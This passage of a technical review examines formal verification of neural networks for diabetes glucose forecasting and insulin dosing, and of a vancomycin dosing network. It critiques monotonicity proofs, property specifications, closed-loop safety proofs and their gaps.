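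The training data came from people aged 11 to 57 with type 1 diabetes, who wore a glucose sensor and an insulin pump for about 38 days each during the observation period of a clinical trial. The first network, M1, is an ordinary network with two layers of eight neurons. M2 splits the first layer so that some neurons receive only glucose and the others only insulin. Dutta and colleagues had given this layout to the predictors that their controller used to choose doses. M3 is M2 with limits on the signs of its weights.

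| Network | Root-mean-square error at 60 minutes | Forecasts within 20% of the true value | "More insulin never raises the forecast" |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1, ordinary | 46 mg/dL | 63% | violated |
| M2, split first layer | 47 mg/dL | 62% | violated |
| M3, split layer and constrained signs | 46 mg/dL | 61% | proved |

All three networks had lower errors than the 56 mg/dL from forecasting no change, so they had learned something. The accuracy columns give a developer no reason to prefer M3.

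In M1 and M2, an extra 0.1 units of insulin could raise the forecast by almost 25 mg/dL. M2's largest rise was about 250 mg/dL per unit, for the dose given 15 minutes earlier. For comparison, *Forecasting accuracy is not enough* (Ibrahim, Banjar and colleagues, 2026) lists the correction settings of 13 people with type 1 diabetes, which give the drop in glucose each person expects from one unit. They range from 14 to 73 mg/dL, with a mean of 32. M2's largest effect was therefore in the wrong direction and about eight times the size of the mean setting.

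The first counterexample was easy to dismiss because its glucose readings (176, 151, 176, 151, 127, 102 and 77) formed a zigzag that patients' data seldom contain. The solver had searched for the worst case within the input limits, which allowed histories that a sensor would be unlikely to record.

Kushner and colleagues answered the objection by removing the solver's freedom to invent glucose histories. They took 10,800 real seven-reading traces from the trial, fixed the glucose inputs to each in turn, and let only the insulin vary. The largest violations were nearly the same as before. One of the new counterexamples for M2 looks like this:

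| Minutes before the forecast | 30 | 25 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | Forecast for 60 minutes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose (mg/dL) | 81 | 79 | 77 | 76 | 75 | 72 | 43 | |
| Insulin, first copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 181.4 mg/dL |
| Insulin, second copy (units) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 207.7 mg/dL |

The glucose values come from a patient, but the solver still chose the insulin values. The last reading is 29 mg/dL lower than the one five minutes earlier, which exceeds the original check's limit of 25 mg/dL. The drop may well be a sensor error, but a device in use will receive those too. Limits that look generous can therefore still exclude inputs that occur in practice, and a proof within them would not have covered these readings.

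Even without the extra insulin, the forecast of 181 mg/dL is odd for someone at 43 mg/dL. A likely explanation is that people who reach 43 mg/dL usually eat or drink sugar, often without logging it, so the records show a strong rebound.

The violations were markedly smaller when all glucose readings lay between 180 and 300 mg/dL than when they were in the normal or low ranges. Kushner and colleagues suggest that this is because people with high glucose often take a correction dose without eating, so the training data show insulin followed by a fall in glucose. Readings above 180 made up 48% of the training data and readings below 70 only 6%. The networks were therefore least reliable about insulin at low glucose, where a dosing mistake does the most damage. Large doses were also rare, with 98% of the insulin values below 0.1 units. Allowing test doses of up to 10 units, about twice the largest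 in the data, did not increase the largest violations, which suggests that these already occur at small doses.

### Why constrained signs amount to a proof

M3 passes for a reason that needs no solver. Take a toy predictor with one glucose reading g and one insulin dose u:

forecast = ReLU(g − 20) + 10 · ReLU(4 − u).

Insulin enters its neuron with weight −1, and that neuron enters the output with weight +10. If a dose u′ is larger than a dose u, then 4 − u ≥ 4 − u′. The ReLU preserves this inequality, because s ≥ t implies max(0, s) ≥ max(0, t). Multiplying both sides by 10 and adding the same glucose term to both also preserve it. Increasing the dose from u to u′ therefore never raises the forecast.

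The proof depends only on the signs of the two weights, so it would also work for other weights with the same signs. For a network with more layers, the same steps are repeated for each further layer. In general, the forecast can't rise as an input increases if the product of the weights along every path from that input to the output is zero or negative. This holds for all input values, including doses that no patient has ever taken.

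To train M3, Kushner and colleagues required weights of zero or less from the insulin inputs to the first layer and weights of zero or more after it. Whenever a training step gave a weight the wrong sign, they set it to zero. They could leave the weights on the glucose inputs unconstrained because the first layer was split, so no insulin passes through those weights.

The sign rule is sufficient but not necessary. Add a third neuron to the toy predictor:

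forecast = ReLU(g − 20) + 10 · ReLU(4 − u) + 5 · ReLU(u − 1).

The new path has a positive product, +5, so the network breaks the sign rule. But for doses from 0 to 4 units the forecast only falls, by 10 mg/dL per unit up to 1 unit and by 5 mg/dL per unit after that. A two-copy check over this range would find a maximum increase of zero and prove the property. Over the range from 0 to 5 units it would find a counterexample, such as 4 units against 4.1, where the forecast rises by 0.5 mg/dL. Solvers can certify networks that the sign rule would reject, but only for the range of doses they are given.

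*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) uses optimisation to prove or reject monotonicity for any piecewise-linear network, without requiring a special architecture. This check is harder than local robustness in one respect, because it covers the whole input domain. However, *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking the monotonicity of an arbitrary trained network has the same worst-case complexity as certifying its robustness, so the same solvers can be used for both. The result also matters for clinical risk scores, because regulations require that some of them never fall when a risk factor rises.

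Kushner and colleagues concluded from their results that guarantees over a wide range of inputs are hard to get unless the network's layout and weights enforce them. M1 and M2 support this, but they are only two networks, both trained on the same data.

### Properties chosen to fit the network

Bagheri and colleagues tried to prove properties of a glucose predictor beyond the direction of insulin's effect. Their network takes an hour of glucose, insulin and meal values as 36 inputs and has layers of 8, 8 and 6 neurons. The last layer outputs the forecasts for the next 30 minutes. They trained the network on 40 days of data from each of 30 virtual patients, simulated with the UVA-Padova equations, after dropping ten patients because their glucose values went negative.

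The network's error was 3.03 mg/dL, far below the team's limit of 12 mg/dL, but the data were easy because 99.75% of the samples lay in the normal range. The team wrote formulas for seven physiological requirements, took the input ranges from the smallest and largest values in the data, and chose thresholds from the literature. The verifier found that the network violated every requirement.

Next, they narrowed the input ranges and adjusted the thresholds by what they call "try and test". They also ran the narrowed properties on a larger network with 128, 64 and 6 neurons (one column heading in the paper gives the last number as 8). In the results below, the properties in the first two rows limit the change from one five-minute value to the next, and the others limit the forecast for 30 minutes ahead.

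| Glucose history (mg/dL) | Other inputs | Required of the forecast (mg/dL) | 8-8-6 | 128-64-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130–180 | insulin and meals from 0 to 1 | steps of at most 20 | proved | proved |
| 109–180 | insulin and meals from 0 to 1 | steps of at most 20 | proved | proved in 16 days |
| 212–230 | insulin of 5 at the first step | at most 230 | violated | proved |
| 211–220 | insulin of 5 at the last step | at most 230 | proved | proved |
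| 212–222 | insulin of 5 at the last step | below 220 | proved | violated |
| 180 | meal of 20 at the last step | above 210 | violated | proved |
| 180 | meal of 20 at the last step | above 200 | proved | proved |
| 180–183 | meal of 20 at the last step | above 200 | violated | proved |

The proof that took 16 days was for a network with only 192 hidden neurons. Bagheri and colleagues preferred the verifier nnenum, but it stopped with an error on that property, so they used Marabou. The best tools of 2026 would probably be much faster, but the collision-avoidance networks they handle easily have only five inputs, while the glucose predictor has 36.

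Several of the formulas do not express the requirements they stand for. One requirement is that insulin has an inverse effect on glucose, but its formula requires only that at least one forecast lie below some level after a large enough dose. The formula concerns a single run of the network, so it cannot compare a larger dose with a smaller one. Under the formula in the fourth row of the table, a network that forecast 215 mg/dL without the insulin and 225 with it would pass, even though it predicted that insulin raises glucose. Kushner and colleagues use two copies of the network to detect this error.

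Another requirement is that glucose change by more than a threshold α within some number of minutes after a bolus. The printed formula instead requires some later forecast to exceed the first by at least α. If α is positive, the network has to predict a rise after insulin. If α is negative, the formula allows a fall but does not require one, since a constant forecast would satisfy it. The formula was probably meant to require a change in either direction, or a fall.

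The formula that Bagheri and colleagues use for both the delay and the peak of insulin is also flawed, because a good predictor would violate it. If a patient at 150 mg/dL takes a dose, the formula requires the forecast for five minutes later to be outside the normal range, a change of at least 30 mg/dL. Some of the failures may therefore be due to the formulas, which weakens the evidence against the network from every property failing at first.

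The properties that passed after the adjustments are true of the network. In the fourth row, no glucose history between 211 and 220 mg/dL, combined with that insulin and no meal, can produce a forecast above 230. But the team chose the range and the limit by trying values until the solver could prove the property, and no clinician had asked for a limit of 230. The proof therefore shows what the network does, but not whether that is good enough. It has the same weakness as a statistical hypothesis chosen after looking at the data.

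Such a description can still be useful, because an engineer could turn the proved ranges into a monitor that ignores the network whenever the readings fall outside them. The ranges here are too narrow for that, since a whole hour of readings would have to stay within a band of about 10 mg/dL. The two networks also had opposite results on four of the eight narrowed properties, including one that the small network passed and the large one failed. Setting the thresholds with physicians before running the verifier would avoid the problem.

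### Predictors that conform by construction

Since 2020, several groups have tried to build the right response to insulin into the predictor. Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Insulin Dosage Decision Based on Physiology-Constrained Gaussian Process Learning*, did this with a proof, though for a Gaussian process rather than a neural network. Their model forecasts the next change in glucose as a linear term plus a sum of smooth bumps, one around each training example. The bumps can rise with insulin, but each has a maximum slope that can be calculated. The constraint makes the linear term fall with insulin faster than all the bumps together could rise, so the forecast falls as insulin increases. A matching constraint makes the forecast rise with carbohydrate.

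They tested the model on hospital records from 40 people with type 1 diabetes and 55 with type 2. Nearly 100% of the constrained model's predictions moved in the right direction, compared with 67.8% of the unconstrained model's predictions for type 1 and 59.4% for type 2. The constraints did not reduce accuracy. In type 2 diabetes, the mean error after meals was 34.2 mg/dL with the constraints and 41.3 mg/dL without them. The proof covers one forecasting step of 15 or 60 minutes, but a full forecast feeds each predicted value into the next step, which may be why the constrained model fell slightly short of 100%.

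*Deep Learning Algorithms for Blood Glucose Forecasting in Type 1 Diabetes*, Calzavara's thesis from the University of Padua, presents a neural network whose forecasts increase with carbohydrate and decrease with insulin. Calzavara and co-workers published a monotonic network called PhyNet in 2026. *Enhancing the Physiological Plausibility of GAN-Generated Blood Glucose in Type 1 Diabetes* (Pellizzari, Prendin and colleagues, 2025) applied monotonicity constraints to a network that generates artificial glucose traces. With the constraints, the traces responded more plausibly to insulin and carbohydrate, and the overall distribution of glucose values did not change significantly.

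Roquemen-Echeverri, Kushner and colleagues (2025), in *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics*, reused the two-copy check on a larger scale. A digital twin is a model of one person's glucose. Their shared model for all patients consists of ten networks with 60 to 248 hidden neurons each. Each network computes how fast one quantity in the body changes, such as insulin in the blood or glucose in the tissues. The standard differential equations determine whether each rate should rise or fall as each input increases, and the team checked whether the networks respond the same way.

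Two of the ten parts passed completely. The other eight had violations that the team considered negligible, and the largest for blood glucose was 0.02 mg/dL. The proofs cover each part separately, so they do not by themselves establish that more insulin lowers the simulated glucose over five hours.

To turn the shared model into a twin, the team added a network for each person, with layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons, which takes inputs including the effects of insulin and corrects the rate at which glucose changes. They report no check of this network, so the sum of its output and the verified model's could respond to insulin in either direction. The twins matched measurements well on average, with a simulated time in range of 75.1% against 74.4% measured across 394 people. This comparison covers only the doses people took, so it doesn't guarantee that the twins are accurate for other doses.

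*Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* (2022) controls the network's output instead of its weights. The method condenses the training data into a small set of representative examples, divides the possible inputs into regions around them, and uses a trusted reference model to calculate output limits for each region. A wrapper then keeps the network's output inside those limits. On an artificial pancreas, a car and a drone, the wrapped networks conformed to their reference models an order of magnitude better than networks trained ordinarily or with penalties.

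The guarantee is only as good as the reference model. It limits how far the network's forecast can be from that model, but it doesn't ensure that the forecast falls when insulin increases. If the limits for a region are 20 mg/dL apart, the forecast can still rise by several mg/dL with extra insulin and stay within them.

### Low error with the wrong response

Two studies from October 2026 measured how often models that forecast glucose well predict the wrong effect of insulin. Zhang and colleagues trained six predictors for each of 25 people on automated insulin delivery: a simple physiological equation and five neural networks. The networks included a GRU and an LSTM, two recurrent types that carry a memory from one reading to the next. The team then added a correction dose of up to 2 units to the input at moments when glucose was at least 180 mg/dL, and counted how often the forecast fell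 or stayed the same.

At the largest dose, 85% of responses were correct for the paper's own network, which was trained with guidance from a physiological equation. The share was 71% for the same type of network without the guidance, 41% for a transformer, 11% for the GRU and 1% for the LSTM. However, the GRU had the lowest median error of all six predictors at 30 and 60 minutes when the records included background insulin. All the networks received carbohydrate entries as an input, so logging meals did not prevent the incorrect responses. The simple equation always responded correctly because its form fixes the signs, but its error at 30 minutes was 18.9 mg/dL, compared with 15.8 mg/dL for the GRU.

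The guided network's 85% is a test result on sampled moments, not a proof, and the training penalty evidently left many wrong responses. Even the correct responses were weak. A 2-unit correction lowered the 60-minute forecast by a median of 3.9 mg/dL. At the average setting in Ibrahim and colleagues' group, 2 units should eventually lower glucose by about 64 mg/dL. Only part of that drop falls within the first hour, but 3.9 still seems too little. Checking for monotonicity would not reveal this, because monotonicity requires only that the response go in the right direction.

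Ibrahim and colleagues found the same separation in two groups, of 13 and 12 people. The plain LSTM, which had no physiological features, made the smallest errors one step ahead. But when each network fed its own forecasts back in for two hours, repeating the last reading gave smaller errors than any of the networks at 60 and 120 minutes. That rule has no insulin input, so choosing by error alone would select a model that can't represent treatment. The result may not extend to networks that forecast an hour ahead in one step, and Kushner and colleagues' networks did beat the same rule.

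In an audit with graded insulin doses, the network that Ibrahim and colleagues trained with a penalty for forecasts in the wrong direction responded correctly in both groups. When the network was trained without the penalty, its forecast moved the wrong way. They describe the audit as a preliminary screen, not a validation of safety.

### From a wrong forecast to a patient

No patient in the studies above received a dose based on any of these networks. Cai and colleagues came closest, by replaying hospital records and having an algorithm propose insulin doses from the forecasts. In their examples, the version with the constraints changed the dose by 1 or 2 units in a sensible direction, while the version without them tended to adjust it the wrong way. The patients had already received the doses their clinicians prescribed, so the comparison shows wrong recommendations but no injuries.

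A counterexample in a predictor also does not necessarily lead to a wrong dose. In the real trace that Kushner and colleagues found, the extra 0.1 units had been delivered 15 minutes earlier, and no controller can undo a past dose. If the network made the same mistake about the present dose, a controller would receive a forecast of 181 mg/dL or more and calculate that less insulin would lower it. It would then hold back insulin, which happens to be right for someone at 43 mg/dL. The dangerous combination is a low forecast and a prediction that more insulin would raise it, because the controller would then add insulin to prevent a low. Whether that insulin reaches the patient depends on the rest of the device, such as a cap on the dose or a rule that stops the pump when the sensor reads below 70 mg/dL.

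## Proofs that a dosing controller cannot overdose the patient

The toy network in the first section kept every dose under 2 units and still ordered 24 units in an hour. To prove that a controller can't overdose anyone, researchers need a model of the body, limits on meals and other disturbances, and an argument that covers every dose in the series. As of late 2026, nobody appears to have published such a proof for a neural network that doses insulin. Proofs exist for insulin controllers without neural networks, and some neural insulin controllers have partial guarantees. A neural controller for an antibiotic has a proof that covers an unlimited series of doses.

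### Doses chosen by optimisation

Dutta and colleagues put their small glucose predictors, with 16 hidden neurons each, inside a controller that solves an optimisation problem every five minutes to choose the upcoming insulin doses. Each dose has a minimum and a maximum, and the total, including insulin from the past three hours, has a ceiling. As the first section described, separate networks forecast the mean glucose that a dose schedule would produce, a low value and a high value. A 95% lower network, for instance, is meant to predict a level that the real reading will fall below only 5% of the time.

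Early forecasts feed into later ones, so the solver handles a chain of copies of the networks. Among the schedules whose low and high forecasts stay within the limits, it picks the one whose mean forecast ends nearest a target of 140 mg/dL. The pump delivers the first dose in that schedule, and five minutes later the calculation starts again with a new reading.

Sometimes no schedule meets every limit, for example after a large unannounced meal, when the low and high forecasts lie far apart. The controller then drops the limit on the high forecast. If that isn't enough, it also drops the requirement that the mean forecast stay in range. If no schedule meets the remaining limits, the pump goes back to the patient's usual background dose or stops.

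| Simulated patients | Runs | Length of each run | Time in range | Runs with hypoglycaemia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15, learned from clinical data | 1,500 | 7.5 hours | 68.9% | 2.7 in 100 |
| 6, from the UVA-Padova equations | 1,080 | 8.5 hours | 92.95% | 3.6 in 180 |

These figures average 79% time in range when weighted by runs, so the overall 73.2% that Dutta and colleagues report must come from some other weighting. Hypoglycaemia occurred in about 62 of the 2,580 runs.

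The solver's guarantee covers only the networks' forecasts, and only when the full problem has a solution. Even a perfect 95% lower network would forecast too high a value for one reading in 20, which is more than once every two hours on average. The networks can also predict the wrong effect of insulin, since Kushner and colleagues found that a network with this layout forecast a rise in glucose after extra insulin. The fallback, which takes over when the forecasts are least certain, has no guarantee.

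In the clinical-data runs, the simulated patient was also a neural network. Dutta and colleagues concede that training it and the controller on the same records may make the results better than they would be with real patients. They add that a learned patient model brings extra noise, which could explain some of the instability they saw.

### Computing every possible night

Closed-loop verification of insulin controllers began with simpler algorithms. One approach, called falsification, searches simulations for a run that violates a given property. An early study used it to test six properties of a classical feedback controller and found violations of three. It found none for the other three, which concerned prolonged low and high glucose, but a failed search does not prove that a property always holds. A separate group proved that a controller for use during surgery was safe over ranges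 of patient parameters, but left out meals and sensor noise.

*Formal Verification of a Multi-Basal Insulin Infusion Control Model* (Chen, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan, 2017) covers a controller with no neural network. It switches between five fixed insulin rates, the lowest of which is zero. The rate steps up when the sensor reading rises to 80, 120, 180 and 300 mg/dL, and steps down when it falls to 295, 175, 115 and 75 mg/dL. The 5 mg/dL gaps keep the controller from switching rapidly back and forth between two rates.

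The Dalla Man equations model the patient for 12 hours overnight. Glucose starts between 120 and 160 mg/dL, and the patient eats one meal of 50 to 90 grams of carbohydrate at the start. Each sensor reading may be wrong by up to 10 mg/dL in either direction, and the errors may follow any pattern.

The verification tool, Flow*, computes a set containing every state the patient's body could reach during the first five-minute step. The controller then reads the sensor. If true glucose could be anywhere from 112 to 124, the reading could be anywhere from 102 to 134, so the controller might choose either of two rates. The tool splits the set and follows both possibilities. Over 144 steps, these splits could produce more pieces than any computer could handle, so Chen and colleagues merge all the pieces from the same moment into one box. The box also contains states that no patient could reach, which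 makes the result less precise but still valid.

They tried two sets of insulin rates (the paper prints no units) against three properties.

| Property | Rates 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1.4 | Rates 0, 0.3, 0.7, 1.2, 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Glucose never falls below 70 mg/dL | proved | proved |
| Glucose never rises above 300 mg/dL | not proved | proved |
| Glucose lies between 70 and 180 in the last two hours | not met | not met |

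Each run took four to five minutes. For the unproved entry in the second row, the enclosure reached 300 but no simulation did, so the proof may have failed because of the loose enclosure and not the controller. No choice of rates met all three properties, and Chen and colleagues left finding one as an open problem.

A clinician would want a guarantee like "never below 70", but the proof covers only one set of patient parameters, meaning one virtual person. Another person may be several times more sensitive to insulin. The equations also omit glucagon and exercise, and the controller cannot handle a bolus that the patient takes by hand. Chen and colleagues replaced the meal equations with a fitted curve to make them manageable, but did not prove that the difference is harmless. They argue that the original equations themselves only approximate laboratory measurements. They offer the controller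 as a test case for verifiers, not as a design for patients.

If a neural network replaced the switching rule, the tool would have to enclose the network's output at each of the 144 steps. Nobody seems to have done this with a glucose model. When Bagheri and colleagues published their assurance case, they knew of only one other work that verified a machine-learning part of an artificial pancreas, and that part was a predictor.

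### A proof with six conditions

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) used a mathematical proof instead of step-by-step computation. Their controller, which also has no neural network, converts the glucose level into a desired strength of insulin action, then into a desired blood insulin level, and finally into a pump rate between zero and the pump's maximum. The desired insulin action is zero when glucose is at or below the middle of the target range.

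The theorem covers every patient whose parameters lie in stated ranges and every meal that adds glucose no faster than a stated rate. It guarantees that glucose stays in range forever if six inequalities hold. One of them protects against hypoglycaemia. Suppose a patient's basal glucose is 100 mg/dL and the lower limit is 70. At the limit, glucose drifts back up at 0.028 × 30 = 0.84 mg/dL a minute, using the population-average rate from the paper. Insulin that is still acting lowers glucose at a rate equal to its strength times 70. Glucose therefore rises only if that strength is below 0.84 / 70 = 0.012 per minute. For someone with a basal glucose of 80, the threshold is 0.004. The theorem therefore requires much tighter control of leftover insulin in people whose glucose normally runs low.

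Two assumptions weaken the guarantee for real patients. The controller can't measure insulin in the blood, so a filter estimates it, and the proof assumes the estimation error never exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors are normally distributed, 0.27% of them exceed that limit, which is nearly one a day for each estimated quantity at one estimate every five minutes. The proof also assumes that the patient follows Bergman's model, which leaves out the delay before insulin under the skin reaches the blood. Singh and colleagues also ran the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 state variables, but the theorem does not apply to that model.

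### Stability proofs for networks that keep learning

Some neural controllers keep adjusting their weights during treatment, so a verifier has no fixed network to check. Control engineers instead define a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero when the system is at its target and positive otherwise. If they can show that this quantity always shrinks when the system is far from the target, the system must end up near the target.

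de Farias and Bessa (2022), in *Intelligent Control with Artificial Neural Networks for Automated Insulin Delivery Systems*, built an insulin controller on this principle. Its network has 11 hidden neurons with bell-shaped activation functions, and its only input is the error e, the difference between measured glucose and a target of 110 mg/dL. The network's job is to estimate everything that the controller doesn't know, including meals. Their Lyapunov function adds the squared glucose error to the squared distance between the weights and their ideal values. With the learning rule that they chose, its rate of change is

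−e(λe − ε),

where λ is a fixed gain and ε is the error that remains even with the ideal weights. The rate is negative whenever e is larger than ε/λ in size, so glucose should settle within that distance of 110.

The derivation assumes that the current insulin dose directly sets how fast glucose changes. With λ = 1 per minute, as in the simulations, a controller with a perfect estimate would remove 63% of the glucose error every minute, which is faster than insulin delivered under the skin can act. The derivation also allows negative doses, but a pump can't remove insulin from the body. As printed, the formula reduces the insulin dose as glucose rises, so the simulated controller presumably used the opposite sign.

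The size of ε is a further problem. De Farias and Bessa rely on a theorem that networks of this type, given enough neurons, can approximate any continuous function of their input as closely as desired. But the right estimate depends on more than the input. If two patients are at 180 mg/dL, one with no insulin at work and the other with four units still acting, the network receives the same number for each, so no weights can make its estimate right for both. Nobody has calculated ε for this controller, and a wide enough band around 110 would include hypoglycaemia.

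The limit on the weights does more to prevent an overdose. The learning rule keeps their overall size (the square root of the sum of their squares) at or below 30,000. Each of the 11 activations is at most 1, so the network's output can't exceed 30,000 × √11, or about 100,000 microunits a minute, which is 6 units an hour. Like the toy network's 2-unit limit, this bound holds for every input but doesn't stop doses from adding up. Four hours at the maximum rate would deliver 24 units.

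De Farias and Bessa simulated the controller on 20 virtual patients for a week and on one for 63 days, using equations that do include the delay in absorbing insulin from under the skin. Time in range was above 95% in every scenario. The evidence that the controller copes with delayed insulin comes from these simulations, which used 21 sets of parameters that each varied by 10% over the day.

### A checked limit around an unchecked network

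An engineer can also leave the network unverified and prove properties of the software around it. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024) does this for an insulin app that lets users load any dosing network, including a malicious one.

Every five minutes, the network and a classical feedback formula each compute an insulin rate. The network is meant to anticipate meals, while the formula reacts only to measured glucose and to insulin already delivered. The app adds up how much the network's doses have exceeded the formula's over the past three hours. As long as this excess is smaller than three hours' worth of background insulin, the network controls the pump. Beyond that, the app reduces the network's dose to stay within the limit. The reasoning is that all correct algorithms deliver about the same insulin in the long run, because food determines how much a person needs,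 and that the liver's steady release of glucose will use up a surplus of this size.

To test the limit, Venugopalan and colleagues multiplied a network's doses by ten for 21 virtual patients. Without the limit, time in range dropped from 88.44% to zero, and the patients spent all their time in hypoglycaemia. With it, time in range was 78.22%. When the doses were not multiplied, the limit reduced time in range only slightly, from 88.44% to 86.84%. The feedback formula alone achieved 82.48%.

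The proofs cover the functions that calculate and limit doses. The team translated their code line by line from Swift, the language of the app, into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover. They found nine bugs during this work, none in the core algorithms. Some were in user settings that interacted with the dosing code in ways nobody had noticed.

They also proved a property of a check that compares the patient's glucose with the app's calculations. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than calculated, the app stops insulin, and after two hours of this it hands control to the user. The app has only sensor readings, but the proof concerns true glucose. Dafny allows variables that exist only in the proof, not in the running program. The team used one for the true level and linked it to the reading through the sensor maker's error limits. In 90 days of use by one person,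 the check was active 9% of the time and never for longer than 65 minutes.

These proofs do not cover the network or establish that glucose stays above 70 mg/dL. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still cause low glucose. For someone who needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, the network may get 3 units ahead of that need. At the average correction setting in Ibrahim and colleagues' group, 32 mg/dL per unit, those 3 units would eventually lower glucose by 96 mg/dL. Stopping the background dose for three hours eventually offsets the surplus, but the surplus acts earlier than the insulin it replaces, so glucose dips first. The proofs also apply only to the Dafny version of the code. The team copies changes back into Swift by hand and relies on unit tests to show that the two versions match.

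*GlucOS* keeps its trusted part simple, whereas *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a design that checks doses with a learned model. The model forecasts glucose for each of the network's top-ranked doses, combined with several possible meal sizes. The software penalises a dose if its lowest forecast falls below a threshold, which is set above 70 mg/dL to allow for forecasting errors. This check looks further ahead than a cap and can catch insulin that builds up over several doses. But if the model has learned that insulin raises glucose, as several predictors in the previous section had, the software could approve a dose it should reject.

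### A proof for an antibiotic

Vancomycin is an antibiotic for severe bacterial infections. Too much can damage the kidneys, and too little can leave the infection untreated. Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, trained a network to choose a dose every 12 hours. They proved that in a simple model of the body, no series of the network's doses can raise the drug's level in the blood above a limit.

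Sirman and colleagues divided the proof between two kinds of software. A verifier checks a property of the network that concerns a single dose. A proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, then extends the result to any number of doses. Verifiers accept only linear constraints, and reachability tools accumulate error with each step, so neither could have covered unlimited time alone. The closest precedent they name is a method that Teuber and co-workers applied to aircraft collision avoidance.

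The patient model treats the body as one container of volume V. The drug enters the blood from the gut at a rate constant k_a and leaves at a rate constant k_e. A dose D taken at time 0 adds this much to the level at time t:

C(D, t) = D · k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)).

After a dose, the drug concentration rises, peaks at t = ln(k_a/k_e) / (k_a − k_e), and then only falls. With the illustrative, non-clinical values k_a = 1 per hour, k_e = 0.1 per hour and V = 50 litres, the peak comes at 2.303 / 0.9 = 2.56 hours. At that time, e^(−k_e t) − e^(−k_a t) is 0.774 − 0.077 = 0.697 and k_a / (V(k_a − k_e)) is 1/45 per litre, so each milligram of the dose adds 0.0155 mg/L at the peak.

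The property to verify is that the current drug level plus the peak added by the new dose never exceeds the limit. With a limit of 20 mg/L and a current level of 10 mg/L, the dose may add at most 10 mg/L, so it must stay under about 646 mg. The maximum dose is about 1,290 mg at a level of 0 and zero at a level of 20 mg/L. It falls linearly between those levels, which is why a verifier can handle the property.

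This rule is stricter than the model requires because it adds the dose's peak to the current level without accounting for the old drug eliminated over 2.56 hours. After a 646 mg dose, the level in the example peaks at about 18 mg/L.

### Checking the dosing network

The network computes a dose from the drug level, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight. It has two hidden ReLU layers of 128 and 64 neurons. Sirman and colleagues trained it on simulated records of 50 patients over 24 days, with a rule of thumb in place of the clinician.

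They wrote the property in Vehicle, a language that translates one specification into both queries for the verifier Marabou and definitions for the proof assistant Rocq. Marabou checks the property for all drug levels from zero to the limit, temperatures from 36.5 to 40 °C, white cell counts from 7.5 to 20 thousand per microlitre, ages from 18 to 89 and weights from 50 to 100 kg. The safety result therefore holds however the infection develops within those temperature and cell count ranges.

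The exponentials in the formula are irrational numbers, which Vehicle can't represent, so an engineer supplies a slightly low and a slightly high value for each. The engineer must combine these values so that they overstate the effect of a dose. In the example, the first exponential lies between 0.774 and 0.775, and the second between 0.077 and 0.078. Because k_a is larger than k_e, the engineer subtracts the low value of the second from the high value of the first, which gives 0.698. This permits 644.7 mg, slightly less than the exact 645.8 mg. The opposite choice, 0.696, would permit 646.6 mg and let the sum reach 20.01 mg/L.

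When k_a is smaller than k_e, both the fraction and the bracket are negative, so the choice flips. The paper's main text swaps the signs for the two cases, but the specification in the appendix is correct.

Marabou can't handle strict inequalities, so Sirman and colleagues strengthened the property slightly. For levels up to 99% of the limit, the sum must stay strictly below the limit. For levels within the last 1%, the network's dose must be smaller than a tiny value that counts as zero. The network's output is always slightly positive by design, so a real device would have to round such doses down to zero.

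### From one dose to any number

The Rocq proof is by induction on the number of doses. After the first dose, the level stays under the limit because the property covers that case. Suppose the level has stayed under the limit through some number of doses, and let c be the level when the network is about to order another. Every earlier dose has passed its peak, so together they can never again contribute more than c. The property guarantees that the new dose adds at most the limit minus c, so the total stays under the limit until the next decision.

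This step of the proof requires doses to be at least as far apart as the time to the peak, which is 2.56 hours in the example, so 12 hours is more than enough. After 12 hours, the level in the example has fallen to about 7.3 mg/L, and the network may order a dose of up to 818 mg.

The Rocq proof holds for any function with the one-dose property, so retraining the network means repeating only the Marabou check. The same is true for a patient with different values of k_a, k_e and V, which the user supplies when running the check.

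### Testing the vancomycin proof

The induction is sound for doses that the controller gives, but the printed definitions leave out the drug already in the blood at the start. They calculate the level that the network receives at later decisions from the network's own doses alone. In the example, the initial 10 mg/L has fallen to 3.0 after 12 hours, and the first dose of 646 mg contributes 4.3, so the true level is 7.3. The printed formula gives the network only 4.3, and the network may then order up to 1,012 mg. The true level would peak at about 21.5 mg/L, above the limit of 20.

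A device that measures the drug level in the blood before each dose would avoid this error. Adding a term that shrinks over time, to account for the drug already in the blood at the start, would fix the proof, and the induction would work as before.

Sirman and colleagues also argue that the total is an overestimate because the body clears a drug faster when there is more of it. Their model already includes this effect. When a drug is cleared in proportion to its level, the separate curves add up to the exact total, so the sum provides no safety margin. The only margin is about 2 mg/L, from treating the old drug as constant.

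That slack absorbs some errors but not large ones. The table shows the effect of a 646 mg dose at a measured level of 10 mg/L when one assumption is wrong.

| What is different | Highest level (mg/L) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 18.0 |
| True level is 12, not 10 | 19.6 |
| True level is 13, not 10 | 20.5 |
| Volume V is 40 litres, not 50 | 20.5 |
| The dose goes into a vein over one hour | 21.3 |

Measurement error is easy to include in the property. If the reading can be 3 mg/L too low, the property should add 3 mg/L to the measured level. This lowers the permitted dose to 452 mg, and the property remains linear.

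The volume V is harder to set because it depends on the patient's size. V varies with age and weight in the simulated training records, but the property uses one fixed V because a V that varied with the weight input would make it non-linear. A cautious engineer could use the smallest plausible volume, or split patients into weight bands and run the check for each.

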